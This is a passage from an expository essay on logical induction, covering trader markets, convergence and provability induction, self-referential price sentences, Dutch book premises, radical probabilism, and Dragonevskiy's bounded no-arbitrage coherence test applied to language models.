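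The last step is easiest to see with a single sentence, x. As the price of x rises from 0 to 1, the combined order for x changes continuously. If the trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. If it still buys at a price of 1, the algorithm sets the price to 1, where buying cannot make money. If it still sells at a price of 0, the algorithm sets the price to 0, where selling cannot make money.

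With many sentences, the price of one can affect the orders for another. A rule can raise the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, while keeping every price in the range from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, and the trader cannot profit at those prices. Some of them may be irrational, but by searching through fractions the algorithm eventually finds prices close enough to keep the trader's gain below 1/2ⁿ.

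The combined trader's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, its losses would have a limit, so a copy with a large enough budget would trade exactly as it does and make unlimited money. The combined trader includes a fixed fraction of that copy's orders and loses at most $2 on all the others, so it would make unlimited money too, which contradicts the $1 limit.

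The algorithm always finishes computing each day's prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues say it "does not use its resources efficiently" and call it impractical. Enforcing the budgets alone takes a lot of computation, because checking every world directly means going through a full truth table.

### Why the credences converge

The proof uses the buy-low, sell-high trade described earlier. If the price of x kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could make at least 20 cents per cycle. The trader never holds more than one ticket, for which it paid less than 40 cents, so its net worth never falls below −$0.40. After 1,000 cycles it has at least $200 in every world. Such a trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor's prices cannot behave this way.

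If a price does not converge, it must keep crossing some interval, though perhaps a much narrower one. A trader who buys below 0.500 and sells above 0.501 makes only a tenth of a cent per cycle, but the profits add up without limit. To make its orders continuous, the trader phases in its purchases and sales near the two thresholds, so it sometimes holds a fraction of a ticket.

The proof does not depend on which theorems the reasoner hears, so prices converge for every order in which a deductive process can release them. This includes an order chosen by a troll who picks each day's theorems after seeing the previous day's prices. The algorithm needs only the theorems released so far to set today's prices, and if the troll is a program, the resulting sequence of theorems is computable. The troll cannot make prices swing forever, because a trader already in the market would profit from the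 same swings that let a troll profit from a Bayesian reasoner.

### The limit of the credences

If the deductive process is complete for PA, the limiting prices are PA-coherent. Suppose the price of a theorem converged to 0.9. After the process had released the theorem, a trader could buy a ticket every day for about 90 cents and gain about ten cents each time without risk. By a similar argument, if PA proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ.

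The price of an undecidable sentence x converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one ticket on x for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but in the plausible worlds where x is true, each ticket would be worth $1, so the total value of its tickets would grow without bound.

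This trade defeats the troll who follows a fixed script, reciting "x implies y" for every theorem y. If PA does not refute x, a logical inductor's credence in x converges to a number above 0, because the implications never rule out the worlds where x is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that simple sentences have limits further from 0 and 1. Let κ(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, with a technical restriction on how programs end. If PA does not refute x, its limiting credence is at least C/2^κ(x), where C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor but not on x. Eisenstat's prior has a similar lower bound, μ(x), but that bound applies at all times while x is unsettled, and this one applies only to the limiting credence.

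Even if the deductive process never releases an axiom of arithmetic, a logical inductor's limiting credence that all the axioms of PA are true together is above 0. The same holds for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. A computable prior that obeys truth tables cannot give PA a positive credence, but that restriction does not apply to the inductor's limiting credences, which are not computable even though its prices on each day are.

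### Believing theorems before their proofs

As with inductive coherence, the more useful results concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if every φₙ is a theorem, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. They call this result provability induction.

Suppose instead that the credence in φₙ on day n fell below 0.9 infinitely often. A trader could buy a ticket on one of these theorems for less than 90 cents, wait until the deductive process proved it, collect $1 and start again. However long the wait, the trader would make more than ten cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk. The trader doesn't have to know that the sentences are theorems, because the market includes a trader for every efficiently computable list of sentences, and those with bad lists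 run out of money.

For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though PA can prove this only for each particular input, with a proof that traces the program's run to the end. The sentence "The program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is short and easy to write down, so the inductor learns to believe it by day n, perhaps long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

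The result does not depend on matching the nth sentence to day n. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences in an efficiently computable list of theorems each form another such list, so the inductor also learns to believe two new sentences a day. The same argument works for any polynomial number of new sentences a day.

The inductor also learns relationships between sentences whose truth it cannot yet determine. On day n, its credences in "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but nobody can quickly tell which three, the credences in each group eventually add up to about 3. These results imply inductive coherence.

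If about 10% of the sentences in a sequence are true, and no efficient method, even one that can use the market's prices, picks out a part of the sequence with a different frequency, then the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1. So the inductor gives a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, provided such digits are that hard to predict.

Good credences of this kind may look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, in which every sentence in a group says that the same remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 1/2. But after a large group turns out to be true, most of the sentences so far may be true, and the next group may reverse this. The inductor's average credence still comes arbitrarily close to the frequency of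 true sentences infinitely often, and if that frequency converges, the average credence converges to the same limit.

In the earlier example of numbers that pass a test, Eisenstat's reasoner had a credence of only 5/8 that the next number would pass after a thousand successes. If every number passes, a logical inductor's credence on day n that n passes tends to 1, but the inductor need not become certain that every number passes. For example, for any computable function f, its credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols tends to 1. But its limiting credence that PA is consistent is below 1, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. The inductor therefore does not satisfy Gaifman's condition.

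### Conditioning on a sentence

A user can still condition a logical inductor on an assumption. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ each day gives another logical inductor, for a deductive process that also includes ψ. The user has to cap the ratio at 1, because early prices can be inconsistent. For example, if "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 and ψ has a price of 0.01, the uncapped ratio is 12.

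The same method works for an infinite list of assumptions if a program can generate the list efficiently. On day n, the user conditions that day's prices on the first n sentences. The user can therefore start with an inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and condition it on more axioms of PA each day. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that this can go wrong with the kind of universal predictor used in Solomonoff induction. Conditioning divides by the probability of the axioms, and that predictor gives all the axioms together a probability of 0. The inductor gives them a positive limiting credence, so the division does not become unstable in the same way.

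A Bayesian keeps the same prior and conditions it on more and more theorems, while a logical inductor also changes the credences that it conditions. The inductor therefore doesn't need a fixed prior that specifies the right response to every future theorem.

The post *what are universal inductors again* describes a version in which this difference is especially clear. Its prices on each day form a true probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where each bit represents whether a particular sentence is true. If the traders have mentioned only the first f(n) bits by day n, the algorithm assigns a probability to each of the 2^f(n) possible beginnings and treats all later bits as fair coin tosses. It then uses a fixed point again to find a distribution at which the combined trader cannot profit. With 30 relevant bits, there are more than a billion beginnings to consider.

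Conditioning this inductor each day on the theorems proved so far gives a logical inductor for PA. Its credences obey truth tables every day, unlike those of the original algorithm, which gives credence 0 to all but finitely many sentences, and so to both most sentences and their negations. But if a programmer stopped updating the underlying distribution and only conditioned it on new theorems, a troll could manipulate the resulting credences. A reasoner can therefore obey truth tables on a particular day and still resist trolls, as long as it does not change its credences by conditioning alone.

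### Compared with the Bayesian reasoners

The table compares a logical inductor with a Bayesian who conditions on theorems and with Eisenstat's reasoner, who conditions on announcements.

| | Bayesian who conditions on theorems | Eisenstat's reasoner | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences in undecidable sentences | A troll can make some swing forever | Converge | Converge |
| Credence in an irrefutable x after "x implies t" for every theorem t | Tends to 0 | Stays at or above μ(x) | Converges to a number above 0 |
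| Learning from examples | Depends on the prior | Very little | Learns every efficiently listed pattern of theorems |
| Truth-table coherence on a given day | Yes | Yes | Not in the original algorithm |
| Limit on early swings | None | Known from μ | None from the criterion alone |

The last row describes the inductor's main weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, or make the price of x alternate between 0.01 and 0.99 for the first billion days, without violating the criterion. The theorems about learning also don't establish how soon the credences become good.

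The particular algorithm gives only weak protection. Suppose the trader who buys x below 0.4 and sells it above 0.6 is number 20 on the list. Its copy with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/2²¹ in the combined trader. The combined trader gains at most $1 overall, and the other copies lose it at most $2 in total, so this copy's weighted gain is at most $3. Before weighting, the copy can make at most about $6.3 million, which at 20 cents a cycle allows roughly 31 million cycles. If the trader were number 100, the limit would be about 4 × 10³¹ cycles. Each sentence needs its own trader, so this protection is very weak for most sentences.

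These are only upper limits, so a troll may not be able to cause that many swings. But someone who has to act on the credences after a thousand days cannot rely on a proof that they eventually converge.

### Whether the proof order affects the limit

A troll who cannot stop the credences from converging might still influence where they end up. A small change to the algorithm shows that the logical induction criterion does not rule this out. The change adds a trader who buys tickets on an undecidable sentence x whenever the price is below 0.9, up to 31 tickets. This trader's orders are not multiplied by a small weight.

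If the price of x settled below 0.9, the new trader would eventually hold all 31 tickets. In plausible worlds where x is true, it would have gained at least ten cents on each, or $3.10 in total. The other traders together can lose at most $2, so the combined gain would be at least $1.10. But the algorithm never allows a combined gain of more than $1. The credence in x must therefore converge to at least 0.9. If the new trader instead sold tickets whenever the price was above 0.1, the credence would converge to at most 0.1.

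A programmer could make the choice between these traders depend on whether the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2" before "2 + 2 = 4". The algorithm would still produce a logical inductor for every deductive process, but its final credence in x would depend on the order in which two trivial theorems were released. This artificial example does not show how much proof order affects the original algorithm.

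Other inductors have limits that do not depend on the order. One example starts with a fixed inductor that knows no arithmetic and, on day n, conditions its prices on the first n theorems of PA in some efficiently computable list. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the limiting credences in a sequence of sentences approach some value, the credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches the same value. This applies to the conjunction of the first n theorems, and to that conjunction together with x. The conditioned credence in x therefore converges to the fixed inductor's limiting credence in x given that all the theorems are true, whichever complete list is used. The result also covers a troll who needs a long time to choose each theorem, because he can repeat earlier theorems on the days he is choosing.

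A discussion under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives another reason the limits do not form a simple family. Each inductor is an algorithm, so there are only countably many inductors and limits. But two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, so most of these are not the limit of any logical inductor.

### Faster and finite versions

Recent surveys still cover logical induction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. His example is a program that can read another program's code and tries to determine whether the other will cooperate. A search for a proof of cooperation either succeeds within its time limit or fails, whereas a logical inductor would give a probability in the meantime. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) groups logical induction with learning systems in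 which traders compete, including one that gives each decision to the highest bidder. It describes logical induction's main theorem as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.

Limiting the traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would give a faster but "dumber" inductor. Resisting more powerful traders requires no new algorithm. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* states that reading an ordinary inductor's prices only on certain days, spaced further and further apart, gives an inductor that resists exponential-time traders. Neither change guarantees anything useful about the credences by a given date.

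*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) replaces the endless market with a test that a computer can finish. The test covers a finite set of statements and considers only traders whose bets involve at most k of them. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee with a total stake of one ticket. For example, if a system gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, a trader can sell half a ticket on each for 55 cents in total and pay out 50 cents whichever is true, so the score is at least 0.05. For a fixed k, the time to check all such bets grows only polynomially with the number of statements. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

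Dragonevskiy applied the test to language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15, mostly from asking the same question in different formats or asking about its negation. Training against an adversary that searched for such bets reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative credences until training also rewarded calibration. At the largest size, the most coherent credences were often close to 0 or 1, so some of the improvement came from overconfidence. The test has no deductive process and does not constrain how credences change from day to day, so a reasoner could pass it every day while a troll moved its credence in an undecidable sentence up and down.

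## Adversaries who compute the reasoner's answers, and which losses count against it

An adversary who can compute a reasoner's credences can bet against it on a sentence about those credences, instead of choosing which theorems it sees. Suppose a reasoner buys and sells $1 tickets at its credence, which an algorithm computes exactly. Let L be the sentence "this reasoner's price for L today is below 1/2". L is constructed in the same way as the sentence G was from the algorithm D, but with a price in place of a yes or no.

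If the price is below 1/2, then L is true, and the adversary buys a ticket. Otherwise L is false, and he sells one.

| Price of L | Truth of L | The adversary's trade | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | True | Buys | $0.90 |
| 0.49 | True | Buys | $0.51 |
| 0.50 | False | Sells | $0.50 |
| 0.80 | False | Sells | $0.80 |

The adversary gains at least 50 cents at any price. The calculation of the price always finishes, so its record gives a proof or a refutation of L in PA. Tomorrow he can do the same with a new sentence about tomorrow's price. A reasoner that sees what he is doing can limit its loss to 50 cents a day by quoting exactly 1/2.

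If an algorithm can only approximate a sentence's price, the adversary may never find out whether the price is just below 1/2. He can instead bet on the sentence "the estimate of this sentence's price, computed to within 0.01, is below 1/2". If the sentence is true, its price is at most 0.51, and if it is false, its price is at least 0.49, so he gains at least 49 cents either way.

The reasoner can escape by quoting a buying price and a higher selling price. Let L now refer to the selling price. If the reasoner sells at 50 cents and buys at zero, L is false, and the adversary gets nothing for his tickets. Dragonevskiy restates a general result of Walley's: a reasoner with two prices for each sentence avoids certain loss exactly when some coherent credences lie between them. But a reasoner with a wide gap between its prices rarely trades, and others can learn little about its beliefs from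 its prices.

### Prices that settle at the threshold

A logical inductor quotes a single price, so it has to handle sentences about its own prices differently. Let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 1/2". Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's price for Lₙ on day n tends to 1/2, a property they call paradox resistance.

Suppose the price were below 0.49 on infinitely many days. Lₙ is true on each of those days, so a trader could buy one ticket at a time and gain more than 51 cents on each, just as he could with underpriced theorems. The price must therefore eventually stay at 0.49 or above. Similarly, it must eventually stay at 0.51 or below, because otherwise a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

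However close the price comes to 1/2, it is still on one side or the other. The inductor's average credence keeps returning close to the fraction of true sentences, and its credence in Lₙ tends to 1/2, so the fraction of true Lₙ must keep returning close to 1/2. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that if we select days far enough apart to compute whether each selected Lₙ was true before the next one comes up, the fraction of true sentences among them converges to 1/2. On those days, the price therefore lands below the threshold about as often as above it.

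A trader would still profit if he could always buy on days when the price is below 1/2. The inductor prevents this by keeping the price so close to 1/2 that a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price can trade very little. Suppose he buys one million tickets for every dollar the price is below 50 cents, up to a maximum of one ticket. If the price is one ten-millionth of a dollar below, he buys a tenth of a ticket and makes five cents. If it is one ten-billionth below, he buys a ten-thousandth of a ticket and makes 0.005 cents. Other traders react more sharply to the price, so it has to be even closer to 1/2 to limit their profits.

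### What the continuity requirement assumes

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. Each trader has some margin, perhaps extremely small, within which a price change makes no real difference to his orders. Without this requirement, no market could meet the logical induction criterion, because a trader with a program only a few lines long could buy one ticket on Lₙ whenever the price is below 1/2 and sell one otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents each time.

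The requirement therefore excludes the adversary who reads the exact price of L and trades on it. Garrabrant and colleagues need the requirement because their construction depends on finding prices at which traders stop buying or selling, but it is hard to justify as a fact about real adversaries. The prices their algorithm produces are exact fractions, so anyone who reads the whole fraction can see which side of 1/2 it is on.

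Rounding prices makes a reasoner easier to exploit. Suppose a reasoner quotes prices in whole cents, and let Lₙ refer to the quoted price. No price can then fall between 0.49 and 0.50. A trader can buy a full ticket at 0.49 or less, sell a full ticket at 0.50 or more, and change his order gradually across the gap. He meets the continuity requirement and still gains at least 50 cents each time. A reasoner that always rounds to the same number of decimal places therefore cannot be a logical inductor. It would need more and more decimal places over time, and its opponents would have to be unable to read them all.

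### Traders with more computing time

Continuity does not protect the reasoner from a trader who can compute the prices himself. He runs the inductor's program, finds the price of Lₙ and submits a fixed order, either "buy one ticket" or "sell one ticket". A fixed order does not depend on the quoted prices, so it counts as continuous. If he waits for each sentence to be settled before betting on the next, he gains at least 50 cents on each bet and his losses stay limited.

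This argument works against any market whose prices an algorithm can compute. Some computable trader will always exploit such a market, so the logical induction criterion has to restrict the traders' computing time. For the same reason, no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time trader could then repeat the calculation and exploit it.

A trader with enough computing time can beat the reasoner without using self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, whose value at (4, 4) is already too large to write out. Let φₙ be the claim that the nth of these digits is a 7. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n tends to 1/10. A trader with unlimited time could compute each digit exactly and win by betting on the correct answer.

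| The digit | How often | His trade at 10 cents | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 10 | Buys a ticket | $0.90 |
| Not 7 | 9 in 10 | Sells a ticket | $0.10 |

He makes 18 cents per digit on average, or about $180 after 1,000 digits. If he has only one ticket outstanding at a time, he never risks more than 90 cents, so he exploits the market. He wins only because he finishes the calculation early. An efficient trader can also compute the digit, but only on some much later day, and the inductor must have corrected its price by then.

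Ten cents is the right price for anyone who can't predict the digits, so it would be odd to blame the inductor for quoting it. If it quoted 20 cents instead, an efficient trader could sell tickets on every digit and make an average of ten cents on each without computing any of them. A more powerful inductor, such as one that resists exponential-time traders, might predict more of the digits, but some trader that takes even longer to compute would still beat it.

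### A countermarket for every trader

Conversely, Svozil (2026) proves in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* that no single trading program can make money in every market. The trader in the theorem is a program that reads the prices so far and always returns an exact number of shares to hold until the next price. A negative number is a bet that the price will fall. The countermarket runs the same program and moves the price against the program's position by a fixed percentage. When the program holds nothing, the price may move either way.

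Suppose the percentage is 10% and the price starts at 100. If the program holds one share, then bets against one share, then holds nothing, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. It loses 10, then 9, then nothing. Anyone who has the trader's program can calculate the countermarket's whole series of prices beforehand, without seeing any orders.

A constant price is enough to disprove a promise of profit in every market. Svozil's theorem goes further because the price changes every day and the program loses every time it takes a position. Svozil presents the proofs as reformulations of known ideas and does not claim a new impossibility theorem. The guaranteed loss on every trade depends on exact output, because if a program only approximates its position, the countermarket may never determine whether that position is zero. Some computable series of prices still keeps such a program's total gain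 from ever rising above zero, but it may not make the program lose every time it trades.

Conversely, if a program generates prices that change every day, a trader who has that program can compute the next change and profit from it. In a market that always moves by the same percentage, he can double his money every day. The two results are compatible because in each one, one side responds to the other's program after it is fixed. If each program simulates the other before acting, neither finishes.

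A logical inductor works much like a countermarket, since its algorithm sets prices against one large trader that combines all the efficient ones. But Svozil's countermarket can choose any next price, while a ticket on a theorem must end up worth $1 regardless of the inductor's prices. The inductor can therefore only look for prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing, which requires the trader's orders to be continuous.

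Randomness would give a reasoner another defence, but only against an adversary who has to place his order before seeing the reasoner's quote. Svozil describes a game in which a trader bets on a rise or a fall while the market chooses one or the other, and neither sees the other's choice. If both choose with equal probabilities, neither can gain on average by changing strategy. A reasoner could likewise toss a coin to decide whether to quote just below or just above 1/2 for a sentence about its own price.

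### The premises of a Dutch book argument

These adversaries all take the reasoner's money, but that alone doesn't make its credences irrational. An argument from certain loss to irrationality needs three premises:

1. The reasoner regards each of the bets as fair.
2. The bets together lose money however the facts turn out.
3. Accepting a certain loss shows a defect in the reasoner's credences.

The losses described so far differ in what the bookmaker has to know and in what the reasoner could have done about them.

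| The reasoner's mistake or misfortune | What the bookmaker has to know | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation | The two credences | Adding two numbers |
| Credence 0.9 in "7 × 13 = 91" | The product | A short multiplication |
| Credence 0.1 in claims about remote digits of π | The digits | An enormous calculation |
| Credences that swing as a troll shows it theorems | Which theorems are coming | Another way of updating |
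| Any single price for L | The price | Refusing to trade at one price |

The first premise is doubtful for L. Someone who quotes 30 cents for L and then notices his quote can infer that L is true. He no longer thinks 30 cents is a fair price, so the adversary wins only if the reasoner has to honour the quote anyway. The third premise also fails, at least as a criticism of the particular price, because the reasoner loses at least 50 cents whatever single price he quotes. A loss that no credence could avoid is a poor reason to call one credence less rational than another. It is a better argument against promising to trade at a single price in sentences about that price.

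The usual objection to the other cases, due to Corfield, is that the bookmaker knows more than the reasoner, like someone who bets on a horse race after seeing the result. Defenders of the Dutch book argument can answer that a losing bet on the race could have paid off, since the winning horse could have lost, but a bet against 7 × 13 = 91 could not have paid off under any possible outcome.

This answer depends on what "possible" means. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of "1 + 1 + ... + 1 is even", where the row of ones is long. The sentence has only one possible truth value, but most readers have to count the ones to know which. Under Hacking's weaker norm, bets count against a reasoner only if they lose in every possibility it has not yet ruled out. Before counting, the reader has ruled out neither answer, so a credence of 1/2 is allowed. The man with two credences of 0.51 is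 still at fault, because he loses in both of the possibilities he recognises.

The second premise therefore holds for theorems only if we count possibilities by logic, which a reasoner with limited time cannot do. This is a good reason to prefer Hacking's norm for judging a single set of bets, but the norm permits too much. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals like Hacking's relax the laws of probability until someone finds a proof, but do not specify what the credences should be in the meantime. For each remote digit of π, a reasoner could give credence 0.99 to the claim that the digit is a 7. The reasoner has not ruled out that all of them are, so it faces no certain loss. Yet a trader who knows nothing about any particular digit could sell it tickets on these claims at 99 cents and make an average of 89 cents on each.

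The logical induction criterion fills this gap. Its plausible worlds are close to Hacking's possibilities, but it also rules out credences that an efficient strategy can keep making money from in the long run. The reasoner with credence 0.99 in every digit violates the criterion, and the one with credence 0.1 satisfies it if the digits are hard enough to predict.

### Degrees of incoherence

Another response is to measure the certain loss, since a small inconsistency seems less serious than a large one. Dragonevskiy traces this approach to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who in 2002 measured incoherence by the loss a bookmaker can guarantee relative to the size of the bets. The man with two credences of 0.51 loses one cent if he buys half a ticket on each statement. A person with credence 0.9 in a theorem loses ten cents if he sells one ticket on it.

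If the total stake is limited to one ticket, the largest guaranteed loss also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the credences coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single credence. The man has to move both his credences by 0.01, to 0.50. The other person has to move his credence in the theorem by 0.1. So we can describe the loss as a distance from coherence without supposing that anyone bets.

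Another argument for coherence appeals to accuracy and needs no bookmaker. One standard penalty adds up the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. The man's two credences of 0.51 give him a penalty of 0.5002 whichever statement is true, while two credences of 0.50 would give him 0.5. Dragonevskiy, extending a result of Predd and colleagues, proves that moving to the nearest coherent credences always reduces this penalty, even if one enforces coherence only on small groups of statements.

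Neither approach answers the objection about knowledge. Finding the nearest coherent credences requires knowing which combinations of truth values are possible. This is trivial for a statement and its negation, but for arithmetic it requires knowing the theorems. A person who does not know that 7 × 13 is 91 can accept that believing it would make him more accurate, and still have no way to tell that he needs this correction. A measure of incoherence describes how far he is from the ideal, which may differ from how well he has reasoned.

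### Changing one's mind without conditioning

The Dutch book argument for conditioning gives the bookmaker another advantage, which is knowing beforehand how the reasoner will change its credences. He needs this knowledge to choose the bets he places before the evidence arrives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted that a rational person's credences at any one time obey the probability laws, but denied that every rational change in them has to be conditioning on something the person has become certain of. He called this view radical probabilism.

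Jeffrey's best-known example is a look at a piece of cloth in dim light, which might leave a person 80% confident that it is red without making him certain of anything in particular. The mathematical counterpart is a quick test that makes it very likely, but not certain, that a number is prime. Jeffrey's rule for such cases raises or lowers the credence in A to some new value c and leaves the credences given A and given "not A" unchanged. The new credence in another statement B is then

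c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

If B has credence 0.9 given A and 0.2 given "not A", raising the credence in A to 0.8 gives B a credence of 0.76. When c is 1, the rule is ordinary conditioning.

Jeffrey did not think that people have to follow this rule either. A mathematician who sees a convincing proof of something she thought impossible may not know how she will react until she has studied it for a week. A computer program can be in the same position, even though its code determines every change in its credences, because it may have no faster way to find out what it will believe than to carry out the whole calculation. Its future credences are mathematical facts, and it is uncertain about them until the calculation is done.

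Radical probabilism keeps some rules, such as the rule that a reasoner's credence today must equal the credence it expects, on average, to have tomorrow. Suppose its credence in x is 0.50 but it expects tomorrow's credence to be 0.60 on average. A bookmaker buys a ticket on x from the reasoner for 50 cents. He also sells the reasoner, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever a ticket on x costs tomorrow. The next day, he sells the ticket back at the new price and uses the proceeds to keep his promise. He makes ten cents whatever the new price is.

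### Limiting knowledge or computing power

If losses to any computable bookmaker count against a reasoner, no reasoner that trades at computable prices is rational, as the sentence L shows. One option is the traditional standard, which limits what the bookmaker knows and requires his profit to be certain. He may know the reasoner's present credences, but not its later credences or the outcome of the bets. This seems fair because he has no inside information.

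By this standard, a Bayesian reasoner that a troll pushes up and down has done nothing wrong. Its credence always equals its expectation of its later credence, so the trick with the ten cents fails. A bookmaker who buys at 0.10 and hopes to sell at 0.90 cannot be certain of the swing and might end up with a worthless ticket. The troll can be certain of the swing only because he chooses the theorems.

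Limiting what a bookmaker knows is difficult because, in mathematics, knowledge and computing power are hard to separate. If he knows the reasoner's program, its present credences and the program that supplies its theorems, he can work out its future credences by running both programs. If he knows the definition of π, he can work out any digit. If he doesn't know those credences or digits, it is only because he hasn't done the calculation.

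The other option is to limit the trader's computing power directly, as logical induction does. A trader who buys low and sells high then counts as exploiting the reasoner, even though no particular bet is guaranteed to profit and he might be left holding a losing one. If the swings never stop, he makes unlimited money without knowing anything about the troll's plans. By this standard, credences that swing forever are a flaw, even when the reasoner sees no mistake in any single update.

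Limiting computing power is the more useful standard for a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics, because it identifies the failure that the troll causes. However, it lets a reasoner lose any amount to an adversary and still count as rational, as long as the losses eventually stop. Whether a reasoner counts as rational also depends on which class of traders we choose.

A reasoner cannot avoid the choice by refusing to trade with anyone who would beat it. Svozil proves that no algorithm can decide, for every trading program, whether the program will ever make a profit, even in a market where the price rises by one every day. The proof uses a program that buys a share only after some other computation has stopped, so whether the program ever makes money depends on whether that computation ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

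### Bounded bookmakers for language models

Dragonevskiy's test for language models limits the bookmaker more severely, letting him combine bets on at most k statements. A model "understands" the statements to degree (k, ε) if the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit above ε. In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy asked four models about 600 small groups of statements in three formats, and used each model's probability of answering yes as its credence. He planned to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, and all four medians were below it, at 0.024, 0.000, 0.0001 and 0.019. Betting across formats gave larger profits, averaging 0.151 against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest, but this analysis came later and was not part of the plan. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but the median profit on comparisons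 of mountain heights and river lengths was between 0.43 and 0.48. The bookmaker can win these bets without knowing any geography, as long as he knows how the model answered each version of the question, so the losses can't be excused on the grounds that he knows more than the model. The figures are preliminary, since Dragonevskiy worked alone, had no outside peer review and did not deposit the plans with an independent registry.
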